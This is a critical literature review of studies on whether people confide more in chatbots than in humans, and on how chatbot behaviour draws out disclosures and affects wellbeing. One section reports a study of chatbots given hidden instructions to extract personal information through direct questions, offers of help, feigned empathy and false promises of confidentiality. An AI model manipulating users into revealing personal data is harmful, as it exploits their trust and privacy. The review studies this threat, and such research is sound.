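A more recent experiment appears to show that people would tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. They all read the same conversation, which began with a patient who felt cut off from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined talking to a doctor in person. The others saw it on a picture of a phone screen, as a chat with either "Dr. Johnny Doe" or an AI system called "MindGuideBot".

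Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private mental health information. The average rating was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by computer and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in person and the chatbot was statistically significant (effect size 0.59, p < 0.001), but the difference between the doctor by computer and the chatbot was not (p = 0.15). The paper's practical advice nevertheless assumes that patients are less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor, whether in person or by computer.

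Another problem is that many people in the doctor-by-computer group evidently didn't believe Dr. Doe was a person. When Alsaad and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, this group averaged 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people would rather type to a doctor or to a chatbot, and better evidence about whether they would prefer to see a doctor in person.

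Participants reported feeling about equally uninhibited in all three groups. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that distrust outweighs any disinhibiting effect of chatbots in healthcare, but they did not measure trust. Imagining a consultation may also be a poor way to study embarrassment, because no listener is present. A doctor can offer a diagnosis and treatment, which gives patients a reason to disclose even when they expect to be judged.

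Some patients find clinicians harder to talk to than language models. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders who used language models, several participants said they were more willing to disclose sensitive thoughts to a model than to a therapist. One found it easier to bring up sexual anxiety. Because the study recruited people who already used language models this way, it can't show how common the preference is. Quantitative research on the subject is also limited. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a conference paper, analysed 21 studies selected from 2,197 search results. It examined what leads people to disclose to conversational AI, not whether they would tell a doctor more.

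### Longer answers to people

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) compared what people in Glasgow said aloud to a researcher, a small humanoid robot and a Google voice assistant. Each participant spoke to all three, in random order, in a soundproof room. The researcher secretly triggered the machines' scripted questions from outside, but told participants that the machines worked by themselves and that nobody would be actively listening.

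In the largest of the three experiments, 61 people spoke an average of 127 words to the researcher, 86 to the robot and 85 to the voice assistant. They also felt they had disclosed more to the researcher. In another experiment, 27 people spoke an average of 89 words to the researcher and fewer than 50 to either machine. The 26 people in the first experiment also spoke at greater length to the researcher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

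The researcher stayed silent while people answered, but nodded and moved naturally, which may have encouraged them to continue. Most of the questions were about work, hobbies, friends and health, so participants had little to hide and little fear that talking to a machine could reduce. Word counts are also a crude measure of how deeply people confide.

Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) analysed the same recordings in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* and found no significant difference between listeners in the themes people discussed. This is limited evidence that people were equally open with each listener. The themes, such as money, family and fitness, closely followed the questions, which the researchers had distributed among the listeners at random. The themes would therefore have been roughly similar across listeners whether or not people were holding back.

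Laban and his colleagues tested whether people would say more to a listener simply because it was described as human. They had 22 adults chat with "Chatbot D12" and with "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot with the same script. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, according to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. A human label can also make people feel closer to an AI, according to *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*.

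This seems to contradict Gratch and colleagues, whose participants were less afraid of a virtual interviewer when they thought a computer controlled it. But most of Laban's participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the experiment may not have compared a believed human with a believed machine. Participants may have written more to Sam because they were being polite to someone with a human name, or because they had seen both versions and guessed what the researchers expected. Their answers to D12 were shorter but contained a higher proportion of emotional language, and they did not trust either one significantly more. The experiment had 22 participants and asked about everyday matters, so it is weak evidence of how people would confide something shameful.

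### Interviews by language models

The machines in Glasgow followed a script, but a language model can ask about what someone has just said, which might make its interviews more like a person's. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a small language model or one of two trained interviewers, and told them which they had. The students described one time when they needed help with their studies and received it, and another when they needed help but didn't ask.

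The interviews lasted about as long in both groups, with medians of 28.9 and 28.3 minutes, but students wrote 65% more in total to the AI because it asked an average of 31 questions, compared with the human interviewers' 14. It took about 3 seconds to produce each question, compared with 39 for the humans. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, averaging 112 characters compared with 150, though this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could not rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

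Students could skip any question. Five of the 20 in the AI group did so, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 in the human group did. They may have found the AI's many follow-up questions tedious. But it may also be easier to refuse a machine, in which case having no human listener makes it easier both to admit something and to say nothing. More people also abandoned Schober and colleagues' automated interviews than the ones conducted by humans. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes both reactions among 15 people interviewed by an AI. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed, but some gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to engage a human listener.

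Many people expect the listener to make little difference to what they disclose. When *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) asked participants whether there were topics they would rather disclose to a chatbot than to a person, 14 said the chatbot was easier, 6 preferred a person, and 44 saw no great difference.

### Why the results differ

The main comparisons differ in several ways at once, as the following table shows.

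| Study | Machine, and the human comparison | Topic | Real or imagined | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Computer form; interviewer in person | Mixed, including drugs and crime | Real | Disclosure, pooled from many experiments | More to the computer |
| Schober and colleagues | Automated interview; professional interviewer | Habits, including drinking and sex | Real | Disreputable answers | Slightly more to the machine |
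| Gratch and colleagues | Virtual interviewer labelled as a computer; the same one labelled as human-controlled | Symptoms and personal questions | Real | Fear and impression management | Less of both with the computer label |
| *Digital Confessions* | Chatbot; human | Intimate information | Real | Self-rated intimacy | No difference |
| Laban and colleagues | Robot or voice assistant; researcher in person | Everyday life and health | Real | Words spoken | More to the researcher |
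| Dolan, on Laban's label experiment | Chatbot labelled as a chatbot; the same one labelled as human | Everyday life and health | Real | Words written | More with the human label |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Chatbot; doctor in person or by computer | Mental health | Imagined | Stated willingness | More to the doctor in person |
| Guven and colleagues | Language model; trained interviewer | Asking for help with studies | Real | Length and specificity of answers | More text in total to the model, no clear difference in specificity |
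| Shi and colleagues | Language model; stranger | A recent emotional experience | Choice before any talk | Preferred listener | Most chose the model |

The studies disagree partly because they measure disclosure differently. Those that count admissions tend to find more disclosure to machines, while those that count words spoken find more disclosure to people. Both findings could be true of the same person. Ines might give a colleague a long account of her week that leaves out the dosing error, then tell a chatbot about the error in one line.

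Whether people prefer a chatbot also depends on which human is the alternative. In Shi and colleagues' first three studies, 63% to 76% of participants chose a chatbot over another participant they had never met. In a separate study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, the researchers asked about discussing personal issues with an unspecified "human". At the start, 82% said they would choose a human and 25% said AI (people could choose both). The questions had different formats, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the researchers suggest that people in the OpenAI study may have been thinking of friends or therapists. A doctor is a stronger competitor than a stranger for similar reasons. A chatbot can thus be more attractive than a stranger but less attractive than a friend, and researchers can't see this if they offer only one of them.

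Whether the conversation is real probably matters too, because people's expectations change once they have one. After five minutes of conversation, participants in Shi and colleagues' study rated AI as much more supportive than they had expected (effect size 0.91). Those who had originally wanted a person now rated AI's support about as highly as those who wanted AI had rated it before the conversation. Participants who talked to a stranger found the stranger far less judgmental than they had feared (effect size 1.02). People who only imagine a conversation may therefore underestimate how much they would trust a chatbot and overestimate how harshly a person would judge them.

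The sensitivity of the topic explains less than the fear-of-judgment theory suggests. As the theory predicts, machines do well in the studies of drugs, drinking and sex and badly in the Glasgow studies of everyday life. But hearing voices is at least as stigmatised as heavy drinking, and participants in Alsaad and colleagues' study still preferred to tell a doctor. That study also differed from the others in its measure, its comparison and its use of an imagined consultation, so the table can't show which difference reversed the result.

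The table also cannot explain why *Digital Confessions* found lower fear without greater intimacy, or show what effect a human label has. Gratch and colleagues changed the label during a health screening and measured fear. Laban's group also changed the label, but counted words about everyday life from people who mostly disbelieved it. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. To find out, researchers would need to vary the label and the topic within one experiment and measure fear, trust and admissions together.

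### What laboratory comparisons leave out

All the experiments with real conversations gave participants someone or something to talk to at a set time, and most paid them to take part. At four in the morning, Ines may have only a chatbot to talk to. Waking a friend would be an imposition, even if the friend would not judge her, and seeing a therapist would require an appointment and a fee. Shi and colleagues point to evidence that people use AI for emotional support mainly because it is available, and that those who do often lack human support. In *A Conditional Companion*, some participants turned to a language model when therapy felt rushed, because they could write and rewrite at their own pace.

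Laboratory studies usually measure how much people disclose in one conversation, but the total they tell a chatbot also depends on how often they talk to it. At the Glasgow averages, two answers to a voice assistant would contain about 170 words, more than the 127 in one answer to the researcher. Someone could be less open with a chatbot than with a person in each conversation and still tell it more over a month. More frequent conversations could also explain how a third of AI users came to tell a chatbot something they had withheld from people close to them, even if they would have been just as frank with a patient human listener who was available at the time.

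## How a chatbot's own behaviour draws people out

How much Ines tells a chatbot also depends on how it replies. If she writes that she feels sick before every shift, the chatbot might list remedies for nausea, or say this sounds hard and ask when the nausea started. Asking is a simple form of elicitation, which is anything a chatbot does that makes further self-disclosure more likely, whether or not anyone intended it.

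Designers can vary at least five kinds of behaviour that might draw people out. A chatbot can appear to disclose something about itself, ask follow-up questions, or respond warmly and treat the user's feelings as reasonable. It can have human-like cues, such as a name or a face. It can also bring up things the user said earlier in the same conversation or, if it has a memory feature that stores facts about the user, in a previous one.

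Ordinary chat histories, such as those Karnam and colleagues collected, can't show which of these behaviours draw people out, because each chatbot reply is a response to what the person has just said. Researchers learn more by changing the chatbot's behaviour and comparing what people then say.

### Returning a machine's disclosures

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity, or answering one disclosure with another, affects whether people reveal intimate information through a computer, even though a machine has no real secrets at stake. Sequence, the order in which the exchange unfolds, also has an effect. A second experiment showed that intimate exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions. Moon published the work in a journal of consumer research and discussed what it meant for marketing, the use that Weisband and Kiesler had warned of.

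Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues extended the finding to chatbots in *I Hear You, I Feel You* (2020). When their chatbot disclosed things about itself, users disclosed more in return and, over time, shared deeper thoughts and feelings. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (2021), treated drawing people out as a design goal.

A chatbot's disclosures may also draw people out for a simpler reason than reciprocity, by showing them how detailed an answer should be. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo compared a chatbot that told students its own worries before asking about theirs with one that asked the same questions without disclosing anything. Students named the sources of their stress more concretely to the chatbot that disclosed. Stress ratings based on those conversations came within one point of a standard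 questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the other chatbot. The students may also have felt that they owed the chatbot something in return for its disclosures.

A chatbot's self-disclosure seems to build more rapport when it concerns the user's own problem. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung et al., 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 210 people to discuss a career worry with one of three chatbots, and analysed 170 of the conversations. One chatbot had no persona, and another added generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". The third played a fictional person who had faced the same worry as the user. Participants picked this persona from five profiles that the system wrote after a preliminary chat. The generic remarks improved rapport only slightly. The tailored persona improved it more, especially participants' sense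 that the conversation was relevant to them, though choosing the persona may have contributed to that.

The researchers also had a language model grade each message for depth. With the tailored persona, participants disclosed something deep 62% of the time right after the chatbot did, and 25% of the time after its other messages. With the generic remarks, the figures were 42.5% and 45.4%, so there was no sign of reciprocity.

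The 62% is less impressive than it looks. Participants whose chatbot had no persona still disclosed something deep in about 38% of their replies, even though the chatbot almost never did. The tailored persona would have to disclose deeply in more than a third of its messages before its users' overall rate exceeded 38%. The persona may have affected when people opened up more than how often. The subject of a conversation may also lead people and chatbots to become more personal at the same point, whoever raises it first.

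### Replies written in advance by people and by AI

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, by Tobias Kleinert and colleagues (2026), directly compares the effects of human and machine disclosures. The 492 participants, university students recruited mostly through German student councils, took part in a 15-minute text exchange. They used a version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Some participants got eight small-talk questions, while others got eight "deep-talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory.

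After answering each question, participants read an answer presented as their partner's. The researchers had collected these answers in advance, some from people in a laboratory and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model they had asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer as them. Random pauses made the exchange feel live. Because the answers were fixed, the supposed partner could not ask follow-up questions, comfort participants or refer to what they had written. This makes the experiment a poor imitation of a chatbot, but it rules out several other explanations for why people might open up.

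In the first part of the study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. The researchers measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words about oneself, emotions and social life. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more from one picture to the next.

| Average score | AI-written answers | Human-written answers |
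|---|---|---|
| Partner's disclosure, deep talk | 38.0 | 32.3 |
| Participant's disclosure, deep talk | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Closeness after deep talk | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Closeness after small talk | 3.82 | 4.33 |

The researchers had expected people to feel closer to human partners, particularly in deep talk, but participants felt closer to the AI after deep talk (p = 0.028). The difference after small talk could have been chance. Participants also disclosed slightly more to the AI in deep talk, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It amounts to about three extra words about themselves, their feelings or other people, out of about 200 words written in total.

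Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI's greater disclosure led participants to disclose more and feel closer. This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to answers by an AI or by people, not to answers with more or less disclosure. The AI's answers may also have been more fluent, cheerful or vivid, which could also have made people feel closer. Deep talk involved only twelve sets of answers, six from each source, and the AI's sets scored much higher for disclosure on average. The correlation between a partner's disclosure and participants' closeness (r = 0.24) therefore partly reflects the difference between AI and human answers.

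Another step in the explanation lacks support, because participants who disclosed more about themselves did not feel significantly closer to their partner (r = 0.12, p = 0.14). The paper's discussion nevertheless treats this association as established. A better test would have one model write both more and less revealing answers, then randomly assign people to read one kind or the other.

In the second part, the researchers told another 170 participants that their deep-talk partner was an AI, which was true for about half of them. They felt less close to their partner than participants who thought they had a human partner (3.72 against 4.17, p = 0.028), and they wrote less (an average of 182 words against 198). Their disclosure index was the same, at 34.1, so they probably revealed a little less in total only because they wrote less. They still felt closer to their partner as the exchange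 went on.

Labelling answers as AI did not significantly change the gap between AI and human answers (p = 0.155), so the researchers go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the AI outperformed people only when it passed for a person. The AI label may have reduced closeness to both. The study also excluded people who had mental health problems or were in psychotherapy, who might have more to confide and respond differently.

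### When a machine's disclosures put people off

A machine that reveals more about itself can also make people reveal less. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made small talk. Half were randomly assigned a robot that said little about itself, and half a robot that shared fictional experiences, mainly summaries of conversations with other people. The more revealing robot disclosed something in 46% of its remarks, compared with 17% for the other.

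In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of making a more personal remark were over a third lower for people who worked with the more revealing robot (p = 0.042). These people also reported disclosing less and coordinating less well with it. A direct prompt from the robot had a much larger effect, raising the odds about fivefold, and narrowed the gap between the two groups. People working with the more revealing robot seldom volunteered anything but did answer its questions.

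Pineda and colleagues offer several explanations. Personal stories may seem odd or insincere coming from an industrial robot. Some participants did not think the robot had disclosed anything about itself, since it mostly repeated what others had supposedly told it. This repetition made one participant stop talking, for fear that "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on."

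That fear is a good reason to treat the study as weak evidence against reciprocity, because the robot had shown that it might repeat what people told it. Ines would probably confide less in a colleague who kept repeating other people's secrets, even if the colleague also shared a lot about herself.

A chatbot's appearance may also matter. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to a counselling chatbot's disclosures depending on how human it looks. The 193 participants, all university students in South Korea, saw either a photograph of a woman or a picture of a faceless device. When the chatbot discussed academic stress, relationships and time management, it presented painful experiences in one of three ways: as general facts, as something another person had told it, or as something that had happened to it.

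| Average intimacy rating, from 1 to 7 | General facts | Another person's experience | The chatbot's own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

The machine-like counsellor did best when it described someone else's pain, while the human-looking one did best when it described its own. Ratings of trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. Jang and colleagues argue that people don't expect machines to have feelings, so it seems wrong when something that looks like a device makes a strong claim to an inner life. Participants did not rate any version as significantly more inappropriate than the others, so the problem was probably not that the chatbot was too personal for a first meeting.

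The other person's experience had the opposite effect from the robot's second-hand stories, but the students chose from prepared replies, so they risked nothing personal. The experiment therefore measured how close they felt to the chatbot, not what they would tell it. The highest intimacy rating came from the group that saw the device and heard about another person's experience. That result deserves some caution, because the researchers had removed 21 people from the group after many responses arrived in a short burst and looked unlike the rest. The researchers also didn't test a chatbot with no picture, the kind many people encounter.

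Making people like a chatbot does not necessarily change what they do with it. In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants on features such as empathy, self-disclosure, humour and open-ended questions. These features improved people's opinions of health chatbots (effect size 0.45) and psychological outcomes (0.49). Their effect on use, which included engagement and intention to use, was only 0.11 and could have been zero. The analysis did not separately measure how much people confided.

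### Chatbots built to collect personal information

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) measured the threat by building chatbots to draw facts out of people. They combined three openly available language models with four sets of hidden instructions and randomly assigned 502 people to one of the twelve resulting chatbots. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained its full purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

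With the benign instructions, the chatbot just held a conversation. With the direct instructions, it openly asked for personal information. The "user-benefits" version was supposed to help with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal version did the same and also expressed empathy, validated feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Zhan and colleagues used a language model to count the personal details in each conversation, across 103 categories. Most participants gave the benign chatbots almost none. Participants gave significantly more to the reciprocal chatbots, and more still to the direct and user-benefits chatbots, which collected similar amounts. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The chatbots were therefore better at collecting ordinary facts than deep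 confidences, though some people described their relationships and families at length.

The researchers later invited 50 other people to fill in a form in return for a more personalised chatbot.

| | Form | User-benefits chatbot | Reciprocal chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave any personal information | 12 of 50 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 43 |
| People who added details beyond the form's standard fields | 3 of 50 | 37 of 40 | 39 of 43 |

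The chatbots collected much more personal information than the form did, but the comparison favoured them. The form stressed that every answer was optional and had a button to continue without answering, whereas someone talking to a chatbot has to ignore or refuse a question. The researchers also chose the two types of chatbot that had collected the most information, both running on the largest of the three models. Still, the difference supports the concern that people will tell a chatbot things they would leave off a form.

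People were more comfortable with the reciprocal chatbots than with the blunter ones, although they told the reciprocal ones less. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots as much as the benign ones and were no more likely to report giving them false information. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false details by checking conversations against participants' records on the recruitment site or by spotting obvious inventions. Of these cases, 33 involved the direct or user-benefits chatbots and only four involved the reciprocal ones. One person who used a direct chatbot described feeling interrogated.

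Which approach works best depends on the collector's aim, although Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner. Blunt questions produced the most details. The reciprocal approach produced fewer, but they were more likely to be true, and it caused less alarm. It also combined so many behaviours that the experiment can't show which of them put people at ease. A few participants found the stories artificial, but none complained about the supportive tone.

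Much of the difference between the benign chatbots and the others may arise because the benign ones seldom asked for information, while the three types built to collect it asked about equally often. This fits the robot study, in which direct prompts had a larger effect than the robot's disclosures, and Guven and colleagues' interviews, in which the AI got students to write more by asking more questions. On this evidence, questions draw people out more reliably than a machine's disclosures about itself.

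### How earlier disclosures change later replies

A chatbot's replies can also change depending on what someone has already confided, even when the latest message is unrelated. Kwok and colleagues tested this by having a language model play users with various worries and talk to four other models. They varied how revealing the earlier messages were. For instance, one simulated user might move gradually from public facts to emotional vulnerability, while another was vulnerable from the beginning. They then added the same new message to each version of the conversation, so that any consistent difference between the replies would come from the earlier messages.

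The researchers compared 26 behaviours after different histories and found significant differences in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%). The behaviour that changed most often, in 18 of 32 comparisons, was whether a model accepted or challenged the user's framing, meaning the user's account of a situation and the assumptions behind it.

In one example, a simulated user explained that they were focusing on work and climbing. After a conversation that had deepened gradually, the model Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage their energy, but after one that had been vulnerable throughout, it called the same explanation a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. Here more deep disclosure led to a challenge, but the experiment does not show that it always does. Such a challenge might identify something the user is avoiding, or it might misread an ordinary remark because of an earlier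 confession.

Neither a single very deep disclosure nor the order of disclosures made much difference. Differences appeared in 85 of 416 comparisons when Kwok and colleagues changed both the depth and duration of disclosures, but in only 10 of 1,248 when they changed the average depth and kept the deepest point and its position fixed. They therefore can't say whether depth, duration or how recently the disclosures occurred was responsible.

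The effects also persisted after the subject changed. When a conversation became deep and then returned to public facts, 30 of 38 initial differences were still detectable four shallow messages later, although the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one conversation, a simulated user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and a portfolio. When the user later needed to find the marking criteria for a project, GPT-5.6 Sol advised stopping if the search brought on another attack. A real user might find this considerate, or might regret having mentioned the attacks. Simulated users can't show how real people would react, or whether such replies lead people to confide more.

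Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in recorded text conversations. All eight scored higher than the human supporters on empathy, validation and encouraging the user to stay engaged. When people moved away from a painful subject and their disclosures became shallower, all eight models also differed from the human supporters in how their acceptance of the user's framing changed, whereas only three differed as disclosures deepened. In one recorded conversation, a supporter reassured someone who was anxious about failing a test, then simply asked for the score when the person began to discuss it. With a simulated user who was saving money on a loft, GPT-4.1 gave practical encouragement about the budget before the user disclosed anything painful, but offered emotional reassurance when the budget came up again afterwards.

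## Benefits and harms to the person who confides

If confiding in a chatbot is good for people, a company that earns more by encouraging it may be helping its users. The case against that incentive therefore depends partly on what confiding does to them. It could have at least four effects. People may feel relief straight after a conversation, or their wellbeing may improve for weeks or months. They may come to depend on the chatbot and feel distressed without it. Or they may confide in friends less, or see them less often, because they talk to the chatbot instead.

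These effects need not go together. Ines might sleep better after telling a chatbot about the dosing error, go back to it every night for a month, and never tell the supervisor who could change the procedure that led to the error.

### Relief after a single conversation

In a 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner randomly assigned people to discuss either their feelings about something that concerned them or facts, such as their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In both cases a person wrote the replies because, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, chatbots could not yet respond well to emotional disclosure.

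People who discussed their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood afterwards than people who kept to facts. The benefits and the amount people disclosed were the same whether they were told their partner was a chatbot or a person. Believing that the listener is a machine therefore doesn't seem to reduce the benefits. But no machine took part, so the experiment could not show that a machine can provide them. Ho makes this point herself, and adds that her later research found some conversations in which a chatbot partner was worse than a human one.

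Jingbo Meng and Yue Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, had people discuss something stressful in their lives with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner offered emotional support, disclosed something about itself, did both or did neither. Support made the partner seem more supportive, which reduced stress and worry, but it improved people's view of a human partner more than their view of a chatbot. Support relieved worry more when the partner also disclosed something about itself. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support relieved less stress than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. A chatbot's self-disclosure can therefore draw people out, as Lee and colleagues found, without helping them.

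How much people value supportive replies from AI depends on whether they wanted to talk to AI. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who asked for AI and got it rated their conversations as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a stranger did. People who wanted a person but got AI were also more satisfied than those who talked to a stranger, but did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups that talked to AI, so the difference probably came from what people had wanted. Experiments that assign everyone a chatbot may therefore underestimate the relief it gives to people who would choose one.

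### Four weeks of personal conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI looked for longer-term effects. The 981 adults in the final sample agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and separately to one of three kinds of topic. The personal group received a daily prompt, such as one asking ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group discussed subjects such as how historical events shaped technology, and the third group talked about whatever they liked.

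The table separates the effects of random assignment from correlations with the time people chose to spend. The numbers are regression coefficients, and a positive number means more loneliness, dependence or compulsive use. Readers can compare the signs of the coefficients across the two columns, but not their sizes.

| Outcome after four weeks | Personal topics, compared with open topics (randomised) | More time per day (correlation) |
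|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open topics did (p = 0.02), but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot (p = 0.004). Both differences are tiny. They are also less reliable than a randomised result should be, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked each day, which the topic itself affected. People with open topics averaged 6.02 minutes a day, and those with personal topics averaged 5.12. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can create or hide a difference. The effects of personal topics also faded among people who talked for longer.

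The correlations with time spent talking look worse for chatbots. People who talked more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also included few people who would ordinarily be considered heavy users. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, and the highest was under 28 minutes.

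Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season might explain the changes.

### Growing reliance without better wellbeing

In a larger British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults to talk to a version of Llama, an openly available language model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates. They also altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the high end of this range, it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed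 more about itself.

People liked the emotional conversations more at first, by 3.9 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month while their reliance on the AI grew. On a measure of reliance that included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, people with emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher than the policy group in the first week and 10.1 points higher by the fourth. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3, so confiding seems to have made further confiding easier.

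After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy. Emotional health combined measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group's emotional health was about the same as these people's, while the policy group's was better. The researchers therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit but were not directly harmed. This comparison was not randomised. The estimate for the policy group, 0.09, is also near the bottom of its reported range of 0.08 to 0.25, so at least one of those numbers is probably a misprint. Still, the trial provides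 no good evidence that a month of emotional conversations left people worse off than a single conversation did.

The warmer models put people in a better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also declined. People who used warm models felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and were slightly more comfortable disclosing (by 2.5 points), than people who used cold ones. Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection.

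To look for early signs of dependence, the researchers identified people who grew sadder at parting from the AI over the month but liked it less. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, which is hard to interpret because about a quarter would show it if both ratings drifted at random. The comparisons between randomised groups are more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who discussed emotional topics instead of policy. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, a combination that resembles a companion app, there was one extra person for every 11.

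### Trials that looked for lasting benefits

The clearest lasting benefit comes from Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the app at several institutions. Participants assigned to it had to use it twice a week and averaged about 3.5 days a week. They reported more positive feelings than the control group after four weeks (effect size 0.23) and after six (0.33). Their sense of belonging also improved, while the control group's stayed much the same. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the benefit does not just reflect people who kept using it. The trial did not separate the effect of confiding from that of the app's other features.

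Results for depression are less certain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants. On average, symptoms fell by 0.46 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 more to 0.10 less. (The paper gives a P value of .01, which does not fit that interval and may be a misprint for .10.) Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large improvement to a moderate worsening. People kept to programmes more closely when the chatbot responded to emotions and gave structured feedback, but encouraging self-disclosure had only a weak or inconsistent link with adherence.

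General companionship has produced less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is some evidence against the view that AI companions are inherently addictive, although results from three weeks of assigned chats may not apply to people who seek out a companion and build a relationship with it.

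Talking to another person may help more than talking to a chatbot. In a two-week experiment with 296 first-year university students, cited in *The impact of encouraging utterances*, loneliness and mood improved less among students who talked to a highly supportive chatbot than among those who talked to another student. A company could, in principle, give every lonely student a chatbot more easily than anyone could find each of them a willing peer. But the experiment suggests that students benefit less if time with a chatbot replaces time they would otherwise have spent with a peer.

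### Whether chatbots take the place of people

After one five-minute conversation about their feelings, 70.1% of Shi and colleagues' participants who had talked to AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues also compared whom participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial would choose for discussing personal issues before and after their month with ChatGPT. (They could choose both AI and a person.)

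| Topic group | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

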